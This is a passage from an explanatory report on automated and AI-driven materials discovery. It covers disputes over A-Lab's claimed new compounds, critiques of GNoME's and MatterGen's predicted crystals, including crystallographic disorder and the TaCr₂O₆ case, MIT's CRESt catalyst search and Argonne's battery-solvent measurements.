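| Inconclusive | None | Not counted separately | 4 |
| New to science | All described as novel | 0 | No longer claimed |

Some summaries of the correction are slightly inaccurate. Dairaghi describes it as finding a 12% rate of misattribution, which is presumably five compounds out of 41. But the group judged four of the five inconclusive rather than wrong, and removed the fifth for a reason unrelated to its diffraction pattern. The online article has not been fully updated either, and its one-line summary still gives A-Lab's result as 41 novel compounds from 58 targets.

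### How 36 and three can both be right

Most of the gap between the two counts comes from different definitions of success. In the corrected article, a synthesis succeeds if it produces "either an ordered or partially disordered version" of the target. Leeman and colleagues treat the disordered version as a different material, usually one that was already known.

The two sides can agree that the Mg₃NiO₄ powder has the table-salt structure, one nickel atom for every three magnesium atoms, and no sign of order. They differ only in how they define the target. Under the Berkeley definition, people made the target after A-Lab had failed to, but under the critics' definition the powder is a familiar solid solution and the target has yet to be made.

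The critics found no evidence of the predicted order in 24 of their 36 compounds, but they didn't mark the fit as poor for 16 of those. Whether these 16 count as successes depends on whether the definition of success requires the predicted order. The barium tin zirconium oxide is less clear. If the critics' fit is right, about a fifth of that powder was the disordered version of the target, but the corrected article doesn't require a successful sample to be pure.

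The Berkeley group has practical reasons for its definition. Databases built on DFT, such as the Materials Project, list ordered structures even for materials that form with some disorder. A chemist who mainly wants to know whether certain elements will form a certain framework may not mind if two similar metals swap places.

The critics reply that the difference between the ordered and disordered forms is too important to ignore. In spinels, another family of oxides, the degree of disorder controls electrical conductivity and magnetic behaviour. Disorder also affects the catalytic and electrical behaviour of perovskites. Someone who chose a target for its calculated properties could therefore end up with a material that behaves quite differently. The looser definition seems reasonable for measuring how often A-Lab produces roughly the requested material, but it can't support a claim of discovery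 when the disordered material is already known. The manual re-analysis doesn't change this, because it counts the disordered form as the target.

Some disagreements would remain under any definition. NaMnFe(PO₄)₂ is one of the eight compounds with a bad fit but no ordering problem. It was predicted to have a structure like that of olivine, a common green mineral. Leeman and colleagues think its diffraction pattern looks more like that of alluaudite, a different type of phosphate with many known members that contain sodium, manganese and iron. That would be a different crystal structure, so it wouldn't count as a success under the Berkeley rule either. In cases like this, the Berkeley group's re-analysis should carry more weight than the critics' reading, because the group had the original measurements and the critics looked for only preliminary matches to most of the phosphates. But the group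 was checking its own work.

### What X-rays leave open

A better fit would not resolve every case. MgTi₂NiO₆ and a known magnesium nickel titanium oxide have diffraction peaks at the same angles, with only slightly different heights. Very careful measurements might distinguish the two, but A-Lab's scans took only eight minutes each. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, ordering of magnesium and copper would produce an extra peak at 9.3°, which A-Lab's scans would miss because they begin at 10°.

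In some cases XRD can't even confirm which elements are in the crystal. The predicted pattern of CaNi(PO₃)₄ is almost identical to that of the known compound Ni₂(PO₃)₄, so a good match doesn't prove that the crystal contains any calcium. The calcium could be in another compound in the same powder. An elemental analysis of the whole sample wouldn't help, but measuring the composition of individual grains with an electron microscope might.

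Neutron diffraction is often better at detecting order, because neutrons scatter from atomic nuclei and can distinguish some elements that are hard to tell apart with X-rays. Earlier researchers used it on two relatives of the calcium nickel compound, one with nickel and zinc and the other with nickel and cobalt, and found that nickel slightly preferred the smaller of the two metal sites. Order can evidently be partial, so a sample may fall between the predicted crystal and the fully random one. Leeman and colleagues also suggest growing small single crystals, which give much more reliable structures than powders do. Switching to single crystals would be a considerable change for A-Lab, whose robots are built to handle powders.

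### How many targets chemists had already reported

The corrected supplement makes it possible to check the original claim about 52 unreported targets. Szymanski and colleagues list earlier reports of the same or related compositions for all 57 remaining targets, with these totals:

| | Made, or inconclusive | Not made |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier report of the same or a related composition | 38 | 6 |
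| No earlier report found | 4 | 9 |

The 42 compounds in the first column include the two that people finished by hand. In total, 44 of the 57 targets have some precedent. The "related" matches vary in similarity, and a few are loose. For instance, La₅Mn₅O₁₆ is paired with an oxygen-rich version of LaMnO₃. Still, the original statement was that only six targets had been reported, and the table shows far more precedent than that.

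A-Lab also succeeded much more often with targets that had a precedent. It made or may have made 86% of them, compared with 31% of the others. This is unsurprising, because chemists had already shown that those compositions can form crystals. A-Lab's recipe software didn't have these reports, so the 38 are a reasonable test of whether it can work out a synthesis on its own. But the overall success rate of 63% probably overstates how well A-Lab would do with compounds that nobody has made.

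The four without a precedent are CaNi(PO₃)₄, KBaGdWO₆, KBaPrWO₆ and Mn₇(P₂O₇)₄. If A-Lab made anything new in those 17 days, it is most likely among these, but the evidence for all four is weak. The calcium compound has the problem with Ni₂(PO₃)₄, and Leeman and colleagues called the original fits for the other three too poor to prove anything. The two tungsten compounds would also need potassium and barium to form a pattern that the critics had never seen in a crystal of this type. The critics showed that A-Lab's makers had not demonstrated a new material. Their statement that none of the 43 was new goes slightly further, because these doubts don't prove that the compounds failed to form.

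Leeman and colleagues do not appear to have published a response to the correction. *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* (revised January 2026), a preprint with a title similar to that of their paper, makes the same criticism about disorder against MatterGen, Microsoft's program for generating crystal structures. The Berkeley group has meanwhile changed its methods. Dairaghi reports that its newer XRD software flags ambiguous results for an expert to review.

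## GNoME and MatterGen, two sources of predicted crystals

A robot laboratory needs a list of materials to make. A-Lab took its targets from the Materials Project, and CAMD derived its own candidates from known crystal structures. Google DeepMind's GNoME (graph networks for materials exploration) and Microsoft's MatterGen produce candidates on a much larger scale. GNoME was a search that ended in a published list, while MatterGen generates new crystal structures with requested properties, such as a certain stiffness. Neither includes a laboratory, so nearly all of their output is predictions that others would have to test.

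Google DeepMind (2023) announced GNoME on 29 November 2023, the day Nature published the original A-Lab article, and presented A-Lab as showing how its predictions could be useful in automated synthesis. The connection was looser than that suggests. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe Google DeepMind's data only as a cross-check on A-Lab's targets.

### Six rounds of prediction and checking

*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop much like CAMD's. A neural network predicts the energies of candidate crystals, DFT checks the most promising ones, and the results become training data for the next version of the network. The first version, trained on about 69,000 crystals from the Materials Project, had an average error of 21 meV (0.021 eV) per atom.

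The candidates came from two programs. One swapped elements in known crystals, sometimes replacing only some of the atoms of an element, and produced more than a billion candidates over the whole search. The other started from chemical formulas that the network predicted to be stable, and generated 100 random arrangements of atoms for each one, which DFT then relaxed. Its rules for formulas were looser than CAMD's, because strict charge balancing would rule out real compounds such as Li₁₅Si₄. Unlike CAMD, the search could also find arrangements that no known compound has. Merchant and colleagues count more than 45,500 new structure types, compared with about 8,000 in the Materials Project.

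In the first round, DFT confirmed fewer than 6% of the structures that the network had picked as stable. By the end of the sixth round, it confirmed more than 80%, and the network's average error had fallen to 11 meV per atom. When the network worked from chemical formulas alone, the rate rose from under 3% to 33%. Merchant and colleagues put the rate in earlier work at about 1%, close to the rate in CAMD's live campaigns. These percentages measure agreement with DFT, not successful synthesis.

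### From 2.2 million to 736

Three different counts from GNoME often appear together.

| Count | What it includes |
|---|---|
| 2.2 million | Predicted structures that DFT found stable compared with earlier databases |
| 381,000 | New structures on the hull after it was redrawn with GNoME's own finds |
| 736 | Structures that match crystals other researchers made independently |

The first drop occurs for the same reason that A₂X lost its place near the hull when A₃X appeared. Adding one GNoME prediction can lower the hull below others, and only about one in six is still on the hull when all of them are included. Merchant and colleagues expect future discoveries to push some of the 381,000 off the hull, just as GNoME's finds pushed at least 5,000 compounds off the earlier hulls. When they repeated some calculations with a more accurate form of DFT, about 84% of the two- and three-element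 compounds and 87% of the four-element compounds they tested remained stable.

Chemists made the 736 crystals independently of GNoME. The search started from databases as they stood in March 2021, and new entries kept arriving in the ICSD while the search ran. The matches are evidence for the method, like the battery additive that CAMD rediscovered. The 736 are about 0.2% of the list, but that isn't a success rate because nobody had tried to make most of the others.

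A more informative comparison uses the 3,182 compositions that the Materials Project added after March 2021. GNoME's database contained 2,202 of them (69%), and its structure matched the Materials Project's in 91% of those cases. This coverage is impressive, but the Materials Project had no disordered compounds, so the comparison couldn't show whether GNoME's ordered crystals would be disordered in practice.

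### A hand check of the list

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined GNoME's list as experimental chemists. They argue that a predicted material should be credible, new and useful, and report "scant evidence" of compounds that are all three. They read the first 250 of 2,047 entries in an online selection called GNoME Explorer, then drew ten compounds at random from the full list, which had 384,870 entries at the time.

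Some entries looked chemically implausible. TbSmF₃₀ has far more fluorine than its two metals can bind, and its predicted structure contains fluorine molecules, which are unknown in fluoride compounds. In 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*, Robert Palgrave, one of A-Lab's critics, gave H₂O₁₁ as another example and said most high school students would see that it did not look right.

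A more common problem was that predicted structures put nearly interchangeable elements on separate sites. In TbSmSeO₂, the terbium and samarium ions have the same charge and almost the same size, yet each has its own site in the predicted structure. If they mixed at random, the compound would have the structure of La₂SeO₂, which chemists have known since 1960.

This kind of order usually lowers a crystal's symmetry, so Cheetham and Seshadri could look for its effects across the whole list. Many crystals look the same when every atom is reflected through a central point. The four most common symmetry types on GNoME's list, which cover about a third of the entries, all lack this property. In the ICSD, only one of the 24 most common types lacks it, and that type covers 1% of structures. This comparison is stronger evidence than a few odd examples because it uses every entry, but it doesn't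 show which ones are wrong.

All ten of the randomly chosen compounds had a counterpart in the ICSD, usually with higher symmetry. For Hf₄Ir₈N₄NbZr₁₁, the first step was to treat hafnium and zirconium as one element, since they are one of the most similar pairs in the periodic table. Niobium would probably share their sites as well, which leaves the structure of Zr₄Ir₂N, a known compound.

All ten sampled entries had such a counterpart. The sample is small, but if fewer than 74% of all entries had one, the chance of finding one for all ten would be less than 5%. A compound with a known structure can still be new. Cheetham and Seshadri were impressed that GNoME had found a new composition, Ga₂Nb₂₀Os₈, for a complicated family of alloys.

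Cheetham and Seshadri question the usefulness of the predicted compounds partly because many contain radioactive elements. The GNoME list has 18,138 compounds containing promethium, actinium or protactinium, and another 23,529 containing technetium, neptunium or plutonium, which together make up 11% of the entries. A ton of uranium ore yields less than a milligram of actinium, so the roughly 6,754 predicted actinium compounds have little practical value. Merchant and colleagues highlighted 528 possible lithium conductors for batteries. Cheetham and Seshadri reply that these contain ions such as telluride and iodide, which let lithium move easily but usually tolerate only a narrow range of voltages.

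They do think the approach is sound, and they expect the list to contain some truly new compounds, though they found no striking ones. Google DeepMind told 404 Media, "We stand by all claims made in Google DeepMind's GNoME paper." It added that scientists elsewhere had already made hundreds of its predicted materials, and that it had deliberately put different elements into known structures. The last point is a fair answer to part of the criticism, because a compound can be new even if its structure is familiar. But it doesn't address the entries that are new only if two nearly identical elements stay on separate sites.

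### Estimating the share that would be disordered

To estimate how common this problem is, Jakob, Walsh, Margraf and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, trained a neural network to predict from a chemical formula whether a compound is likely to have compositional disorder. They used 118,684 ICSD structures measured at room temperature and pressure, 35% of which were disordered. On structures withheld from training, the network was right 90% of the time. Calling everything ordered would have scored 65%, and a simple rule based on the pair of elements most likely to mix scored 75%.

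They then applied the network to GNoME's list, which had grown to 554,054 structures within 1 meV per atom of the hull. The network classed 80 to 84% of them as disordered, compared with 39 to 47% of the Materials Project's compounds that are not in the ICSD. The higher figure in each range uses a 50% cutoff for the predicted probability of disorder, and the lower figure uses 70%.

At the 70% cutoff, the network wrongly flagged just under 5% of the ordered compounds in the ICSD test. If it made such mistakes at the same rate on GNoME's list, the true disordered share p would satisfy

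0.80 ≤ p + 0.05 × (1 − p),

so p would be at least 79%. False alarms of the usual kind therefore can't explain the result. The real doubt is whether the error rate carries over, since GNoME's compounds are very different from those in the training data. Jakob and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the estimate quite uncertain.

They also tested the network on two small sets of compounds outside the ICSD data. It flagged as disordered nine of Cheetham and Seshadri's ten random compounds, and 16 of the 23 A-Lab products for which Leeman and colleagues had found a known disordered version. It missed the other seven A-Lab products, so it underestimated disorder in that test.

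GNoME's figure is high partly because its compounds contain more elements, which gives more chances for two of them to mix. *AI-Driven Expansion and Application of the Alexandria Database* (2025) controls for this by applying the same classifier only to three-element compounds. The classifier flags 59 to 65% of those in GNoME and 35 to 39% of those in Alexandria, another large collection of DFT results. Jakob and colleagues suggest a further reason. GNoME looked for compositions missing from existing databases, which grew out of the ordered part of the ICSD, so a composition could have been missing because its real crystals are disordered.

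Yamazaki and colleagues could match only 0.73% of a sample of 50,000 GNoME structures to a known disordered parent. This seems to contradict the evidence above, but they treat the figure as a lower bound because their method counts a structure only if chemists have already made and recorded the disordered version. Most of GNoME's combinations of elements are too unusual to have such a record.

DFT can test the order more directly. *Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis* (2026) reports calculations for 23 GNoME crystals that contain a pair of similar elements, covering every distinct way of arranging those elements. Scrambling the predicted order raised the energy by a median of 0.0001 eV per atom, compared with 0.036 eV for ten crystals from experiments. By Bartel's figure, randomly mixing two elements in equal amounts lowers the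 free energy by about 0.018 eV per mixed atom at room temperature, so an energy advantage of 0.0001 eV would be far too small to keep the elements in order. But the 23 crystals came from entries that had already failed a test of structural plausibility, so they show how false order arises but not how often.

Di Gianluca and colleagues list the classifier's prediction for each of the 34 targets in their furnace experiments. None of the targets came from GNoME, but all came from similar databases. Six targets formed an ordered structure that at least one database had placed on the hull (some of these compounds were already known), and the classifier had given each of the six a probability of disorder of 0.20 or less. Of the ten that formed disordered versions, nine had a probability above 0.50. However, 11 of the 17 targets with a probability of 0.20 or less did not form the predicted structure,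 and nine of those 11 separated into a mixture of other substances. Filtering out likely disorder would have avoided many failed attempts, but most of the remaining targets would still have failed.

A prediction can still be useful if the compound is disordered. Jakob and colleagues point out that calculations on the ordered version can still give a rough idea of the compound's properties. But the list probably contains fewer materials than entries, because several ordered structures may be versions of one solid solution.

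### Generating a crystal on request

*A generative model for inorganic materials design* (Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues, 2025) describes MatterGen, developed at Microsoft Research. While GNoME filters a huge number of candidates, MatterGen is designed to produce suitable ones from the start. It is a diffusion model, like many image generators. During training, a computer gradually adds noise to known crystals, and a neural network learns to remove it. To generate a new crystal, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps.

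A crystal needs three kinds of noise because it has three parts.

| Part of the crystal | What the noise does | Where a new crystal starts |
|---|---|---|
| Elements | Replaces them with blanks, one atom after another | Every atom is blank |
| Positions | Shifts atoms at random; one that leaves the unit cell on one side re-enters on the other | Atoms are spread at random through the cell |
| Unit cell | Distorts its size and shape | A random cell, on average cubic and of typical density |

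The network works on all three together, so its choice of elements can affect where it puts the atoms. The supplement to *A generative model for inorganic materials design* gives the general rule behind the changes in position:

new position = old position + (σₜ² − σₜ₋₁²) × score + √(σₜ² − σₜ₋₁²) × random number.

Here σₜ is the current noise level and σₜ₋₁ is the lower level at the next step. The score is the network's estimate of which direction leads to a more plausible crystal. Suppose the noise level falls from 0.10 to 0.08 of the cell's width, and the network estimates that an atom is 0.05 too far to the right. The score is −0.05 / 0.10², or −5, so the atom moves left by 0.0036 × 5 = 0.018. It also gets a random push, typically of size 0.06. The pushes shrink as the noise level falls, and the atom settles into place.

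Zeni and colleagues trained the base model on 607,683 computed crystals with up to 20 atoms in the unit cell. They then added small adjustable modules to the network and trained it further on crystals labelled with a property. For stiffness, they used about 5,000 crystals with a calculated bulk modulus, which measures a material's resistance to being squeezed from all sides. At each step in generating a crystal, the program computes the network's output with and without the requested property value and amplifies the difference.

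Of 1,024 structures MatterGen generated without a property request, 75% were, according to DFT, within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull, but only 3% were below it. About 61% of generated structures were new by the paper's definition. In another test, the goal was to find crystals with a bulk modulus above 400 gigapascals (GPa), not far below diamond's. With 180 DFT property calculations, MatterGen found 106, while screening a list of existing candidates found 40. Zeni and colleagues caution that some of the 106 could be the same alloy in different proportions.

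How well MatterGen appears to perform also depends on what it is compared with. Szymanski and Bartel (2025), in *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals*, found that swapping ions in known compounds was better than generative models at producing new stable materials, though many of these closely resembled the originals. The generative models were better at proposing new structural frameworks. Zeni and colleagues' own tests are broadly consistent with this. Substitution matched or beat MatterGen at finding three- and four-element crystals on the hull, while MatterGen did better with five elements.

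### The one MatterGen crystal made in a laboratory

The first version of the MatterGen paper included no laboratory work. According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, one referee objected to this and to the definition of novelty, citing the critique of A-Lab. Zeni and colleagues then added a laboratory synthesis and a program for matching ordered predictions to disordered ICSD entries, and the referee supported publication.

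For the synthesis, MatterGen generated 8,192 candidates for each of four target bulk moduli (50, 100, 150 and 200 GPa). Filters for novelty, stability and oxygen content cut the 32,768 candidates to 75. People picked four of these to make, and one attempt succeeded. The product was a disordered version of TaCr₂O₆, which MatterGen had generated for the 200 GPa target. The ordered crystal's bulk modulus, calculated with DFT, was 222 GPa.

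The researchers did not measure the bulk modulus directly. They pressed a tiny tip into the sample to find its Young's modulus E, the stiffness along one direction, and converted it with

bulk modulus = E / (3 × (1 − 2ν)).

Poisson's ratio, ν, describes how much a material narrows when stretched. Zeni and colleagues used a value of 0.30 from DFT. Four measurements gave an average of 158 ± 11 GPa and a maximum of 169 GPa. They claim a result within 20% of the 200 GPa target, which is true of the maximum (15.5% below) but not of the average (21% below). They prefer the maximum because the powder sample probably had gaps that made it softer. This is reasonable, but the conversion using ν is another source of error. If the true ratio were 0.25, the highest measurement would correspond to only 135 GPa, and if it were 0.33, to 199 GPa.

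There is better evidence that requests influence what MatterGen generates. Of the 32,768 candidates, 95 matched experimentally verified ICSD compounds outside the training data and had a bulk modulus that Zeni and colleagues could calculate. The calculated values differed from the requested ones by an average of 23 GPa.

### A known oxide

The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt argues in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* (Materials Horizons, April 2026) that Zeni and colleagues' laboratory product was not new. Chemists had reported a very similar oxide, TaCrO₄, in 1971 and published its structure in 1972. It has the same structure as the titanium mineral rutile, with tantalum and chromium sharing the metal sites at random. The unit cell of Zeni and colleagues' product is 0.03% longer than that of TaCrO₄ in one direction and 0.6% longer in another. When one structure is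 rotated by 90°, the atoms in the two are in the same places, within measurement error.

The main remaining difference is the proportion of the two metals, which Juelsholt also disputes.

| | Tantalum's share of the metal atoms | Chromium oxide impurity | Bulk modulus (GPa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered TaCr₂O₆, as generated | 33% | – | 222 (DFT) |
| Product, as Zeni and colleagues fitted it | 33% | 2% | Up to 169 |
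| Product, as Juelsholt fitted it | 43 ± 2% | 10% | Same sample |
| Known TaCrO₄ | 50% | – | 181 |

Zeni and colleagues' fit assumed that the atoms do not vibrate, which is physically impossible. Vibration and composition both affect the heights of diffraction peaks, so a mistake in one can distort the estimate of the other. Juelsholt's fit allows for vibration and is considerably closer to the data. But it also needs a correction that depends on the instrument, which Zeni and colleagues did not describe, so Juelsholt accepts that 43% may be wrong too. The figure is plausible given the amount of impurity, because the two phases together would contain about 1.8 chromium atoms for every tantalum atom, close to the target's ratio of two.

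One referee had noticed a related warning sign: if chromium in TaCr₂O₆ has a charge of +3, tantalum would need +6. Tantalum doesn't normally go above +5, and the charges in TaCrO₄ balance exactly with tantalum at +5 and chromium at +3. The requested composition, TaCr₂O₆, isn't impossible, because its charges would balance if some of the chromium were at +4.

Juelsholt says the known compound was in MatterGen's training data, but that data had only three artificially ordered versions of TaCrO₄. The real, disordered compound was in the reference collection that Zeni and colleagues used to check for novelty. TaCr₂O₆ has a different composition, so it did not duplicate any of these. Juelsholt blames the failed check on MatterGen's difficulty in matching descriptions of the same structure that use different unit cells, though the difference in composition may also have contributed.

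Whether every new composition in a solid solution counts as a new material depends on the definition. The rutile structure was already known to persist from pure chromium oxide up to about 65% tantalum, so TaCr₂O₆ is an unreported composition in a known series. If Juelsholt's fit is right, the laboratory didn't make that composition at all. The stiffness doesn't support the claim either, since the known compound, TaCrO₄, is closer to the requested 200 GPa, at 181 GPa. Juelsholt also argues that a model good at predicting stiffness should have proposed TaCrO₄. This seems less convincing, because the request was for 200 GPa, not for the stiffest oxide, and the two measurements come from different samples.

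Peng and Zhong cite the reanalysis as a sign that disorder remains a problem for generative models, even those that try to account for it. Jakob and colleagues' classifier also labels TaCr₂O₆ as probably disordered, so a quick check of the formula before the synthesis could have pointed to possible disorder. This is only one example, though. Juelsholt found no other known compounds among MatterGen's published structures except some iron oxides, which Zeni and colleagues had already identified as probable ordered versions of disordered crystals.

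Juelsholt did not contact Zeni and colleagues before publication, and Microsoft does not appear to have replied publicly. On an undated web page, Microsoft describes TaCr₂O₆ as a "novel material" and gives the measured value as 169 GPa. The original paper did disclose that the product was disordered.

### What people have used them for

Google DeepMind contributed the crystals it predicted to be stable to the Materials Project, so researchers can search them alongside other compounds. Microsoft released MatterGen's code and training data under an open licence. The Decoder reports that Microsoft also added the program to Azure Quantum Elements, its platform for companies doing chemistry and materials research.

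One use of GNoME doesn't depend on whether anyone can make its crystals. Merchant and colleagues trained a general model of the forces between atoms on GNoME's DFT calculations, which cover a huge variety of atomic arrangements. They then used the model to simulate how ions move through 623 compositions that were not in the training data. It was useful for picking out fast conductors and required much less computation than DFT. An unrealistic crystal can still provide valid training data for such a model, because DFT calculates the forces in it the same way as in any other crystal.

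Other researchers have tried to find the entries most worth making. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) describes a model that predicts whether a chemist could synthesise a structure, and applies it to all 554,054 GNoME entries. The model selected 55,619 four-element compounds, of which 81% contain at least three metals, compared with 23% of the four-element crystals that chemists have made. In 39,067 of the selected compounds, at least two of the metals are close enough in size to mix, which would make the crystal disordered. The model can't handle such disorder, so a high score doesn't remove the main objection to GNoME's list.

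*A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025) describes a search that included laboratory synthesis. It began with 4.4 million computed structures and kept about 15,000 that scored very highly for ease of synthesis and contained no platinum-group metals. Removing toxic compounds and everything except oxides left about 500, and an automated laboratory tried to make 16 of them. Di Gianluca and colleagues report that it made seven, but that six of the seven were already known.

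MatterGen has helped in a search for ferroelectrics, materials with a built-in electric polarisation that a voltage can reverse. *Diffusion–Model–Driven Discovery of Ferroelectrics for Photocurrent Applications* reports generating and screening 12,800 candidates. The researchers couldn't use MatterGen's main advantage, generating crystals to match a requested property, because there was too little labelled data on the property they wanted. They also found the model unreliable for crystals with more than 20 atoms in the unit cell. Earlier work had shown it did poorly with carbides and rare-earth-rich compounds, which are scarce in its training data.

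## CRESt and Argonne, two laboratories that report what people still do

GNoME and MatterGen stop at prediction, but two American teams, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, started from the laboratory work. Both have described how much of that work people still do. MIT's system, CRESt (Copilot for Real-world Experimental Scientists), searches for fuel-cell catalysts. Argonne's system searches for battery solvents in a sealed chamber, because air ruins the samples. Neither team claims to have found an ordered crystal, and the metals in CRESt's alloys are supposed to share sites at random, so the main objection to A-Lab's products hardly applies.

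### How CRESt chooses a recipe

CRESt began as a voice interface for robots. *CRESt* (2023), a preprint, describes how ChatGPT turned spoken requests into calls to existing Python programs. By 2025, when Zhang, Ren and colleagues published *A multimodal robotic platform for multi-element electrocatalyst discovery* in Nature, the system also had an agent that chose recipes, robots that made and tested the materials, and cameras that monitored the equipment.

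The team used CRESt to improve the direct formate fuel cell, which makes electricity from a formate salt and normally relies on palladium. *Accelerating multimetallic catalyst discovery with robotics and agentic AI*, a commentary by Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025), attributes more than half of this cell's energy losses to the reaction that oxidises formate. An alloy of many metals has many kinds of surface site, and some may suit the reaction better than any site on a pure metal. The number of possible alloys makes the search difficult. Combining eight metals in steps of 10% gives 19,448 recipes. CRESt can use up to 20 ingredients, which would give about 20 million recipes at the same spacing.

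To narrow this down, CRESt's models search scientific papers for descriptions of the elements and ingredients, then convert the text relevant to each recipe into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. Other software adds numbers that describe electron microscope images of the samples. CRESt then compresses all these numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the few combinations that vary most from recipe to recipe and drops the rest. If two numbers nearly always rise and fall together, one combined number can replace both.

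The agent runs Bayesian optimisation in this smaller space and converts each choice back into a composition for the robots. Its selection rule is the knowledge gradient:

score = expected best prediction after the experiment − best prediction now.

The three mixtures in the earlier catalyst example had predicted outputs of 10 ± 1 (P), 8 ± 4 (Q) and 5 ± 2 (R). If a test reveals the true output of the tested mixture and nothing about the other two, testing P scores about 0.01, because results above and below 10 nearly cancel out and P is unlikely to fall below Q's predicted 8. Testing Q scores about 0.8, because a result above 10 would make Q the best choice, and a lower one would still leave P available at 10. Testing R scores 0.004. The rule therefore strongly favours testing Q, although P has the best prediction. CRESt also adjusts the balance between exploring and exploiting as it goes,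 so nobody has to tune it by hand.

After each experiment, CRESt passes the results and any comments from the researchers to a large language model, adds them to its store of knowledge and redraws the reduced space. Ju Li, the MIT professor whose group built the system, says in the MIT News article *AI system learns from many types of scientific information and runs experiments* that ordinary Bayesian optimisation is too "boxed-in". If researchers choose platinum, palladium and iron, the method can only change their proportions.

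The compression step may have a weakness. Li says the reduced space captures most of the variation in performance, but principal component analysis by itself keeps the directions in which the descriptions vary most, which aren't necessarily the ones that matter for a catalyst. It could drop an important property that papers rarely discuss. Li credits the method with "a big boost" in the efficiency of the search, but MIT News gives no acceleration factor.

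### The eight-metal catalyst

A liquid-handling robot mixes the ingredients for each alloy. A brief, intense burst of heat then turns them into metal nanoparticles on carbon. Peng, Liu and colleagues say they chose this method partly because it is easy to automate. An automated workstation measures how well the product catalyses the reaction. In three months, CRESt explored more than 900 chemistries and ran about 3,500 electrochemical tests.

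The best catalyst contained palladium, platinum, copper, gold, iridium, cerium, niobium and chromium. Its power density per dollar was 9.3 times that of pure palladium. This measure can rise because a catalyst delivers more power or because it costs less, and it also changes with metal prices. An alloy with 2.3 times the power density of palladium at a quarter of the cost would score about 9.3, and so would one with the same power density at a little over a tenth of the cost.

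A further test is more convincing because it used a complete device and compared it with the best that other researchers had built. A working fuel cell with the new catalyst delivered a record power density for its type, with a quarter of the precious metal in earlier devices.

Neither result measures how well the agent searched, since both compare materials and not search strategies. Peng, Liu and colleagues say that people would find it hard to match the pace by hand, which is a point in favour of the robots. (Peng has published with two of CRESt's makers, so the commentary is not entirely independent.)

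Ren's doctoral thesis from May 2024, *Accelerating Novel Energy Catalyst Discovery Using Automation, Active Learning, and AI*, had already reported an alloy of the same eight metals after about 700 chemistries and 1,300 samples. The alloy had about ten times the cost-specific performance of commercial catalysts. The proportions may have changed afterwards, and "commercial catalysts" may not mean pure palladium. But the team had evidently found the final eight metals well before it reached the final count of chemistries.

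The three months also exclude the time spent building CRESt, which already existed in some form in October 2023. Peng, Liu and colleagues describe such systems as "costly bespoke systems with significant engineering overhead". They think moving one to a new research topic will require more standard, interchangeable parts.

### Cameras that look for faults

Early in the project, repeated experiments gave inconsistent results, which limited what the agent could learn. If two recipes truly differ by 10% and each test has a typical random error of 10%, one test of each would rank them wrongly about 24% of the time. Testing each recipe four times would cut this to 8%. CRESt averaged close to four tests per chemistry, though these may not all have been repeats. But repeats can't correct an error that affects all of them, such as a badly placed sample, or show that another laboratory would get the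 same value.

The MIT team therefore pointed cameras at the equipment and connected them to vision-language models, which interpret images as well as text. The models can detect a sample whose shape is off by about a millimetre, or a pipette that has moved something out of place. They then use the scientific literature to propose a cause for the inconsistent results and a remedy, which CRESt passes to the researchers in writing or by voice. A-Lab's night-time alerts, by comparison, call a student to a machine that has already stopped.

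The researchers adopted some of the suggestions, and their results became more consistent. MIT News does not report how many suggestions were correct or how large the improvement was, and it adds that people still did most of the debugging. Cameras would also miss some faults, such as a contaminated ingredient that may look just like a pure one, or an instrument that drifts without any visible change.

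Besides making repairs, people chose the fuel-cell problem, told CRESt when to pursue new recipes, and gave it feedback that influenced later choices. By a strict definition this is not a closed loop, since the design allows and encourages people to intervene between experiments. Li calls CRESt "an assistant, not a replacement, for human researchers". In a thesis, Ren also argues that human experimentalists are irreplaceable "for now", because they can think critically and deal with complicated situations in the physical world.

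### The chemistry of Argonne's search

A redox flow battery stores energy in tanks of liquid. Pumps move the liquid through a cell, where dissolved molecules gain or lose electrons. According to *Organic redox batteries* (Canter, 2026), water-based versions can't operate above 1.23 volts without splitting the water, while organic solvents allow up to about 6 volts. However, the charged molecules slowly react with organic solvents and lose their charge, which reduces the battery's capacity.

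The Argonne team wanted to know whether a better solvent than acetonitrile, the standard choice, could make these molecules last much longer. For the charged molecule, they used a form of methylphenothiazine, which is easy to make and strongly coloured, so its decay shows up as fading.

The best solvents for this purpose are also the slowest to test. In the simplest case, the fraction of charged molecules left after t hours is

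(1/2)^(t / half-life).

After one week, 79% of the original amount remains in a solvent that gives a half-life of 500 hours, and 89% remains in one that gives 1,000 hours. The experiment has to distinguish a loss of 21% from a loss of 11%, and a small air leak could easily hide the difference.

### Four attempts at a measurement

*Navigating the path to autonomy* (Robertson, Shkrob and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team tried four measuring techniques before settling on one that a self-driving laboratory could use.

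| Technique | What it tracks | Speed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron paramagnetic resonance (EPR) | Unpaired electrons in the charged molecules | 15 combinations of molecule and electrolyte in four months | One sample at a time, in tubes that people fill by hand |
| Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) | Hydrogen atoms in the reaction products | 3–5 minutes per reading | Complicated spectra that needed human supervision |
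| Gas chromatography | Reaction products, separated from one another | 15 minutes per reading | Air entering through punctured seals |
| Optical plate reader | Loss of colour | Up to 768 samples a week with two readers | Leaks, dew and unsuitable plastics |

The group had used EPR in earlier work and trusted it because it detects the charged molecules directly and its special glassware keeps air out for weeks. But the half-lives of those 15 combinations added up to 3,110 hours, an average of almost nine days each, so screening hundreds of solvents at that rate would have taken years.

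The NMR instrument came with a robot that could load 120 tubes. The standard caps were not airtight enough, and the usual airtight tubes did not suit the robot's gripper. The researchers improvised a seal from a silicone cone and melted paraffin wax. It worked for one to three months, but they had to fit it by hand.

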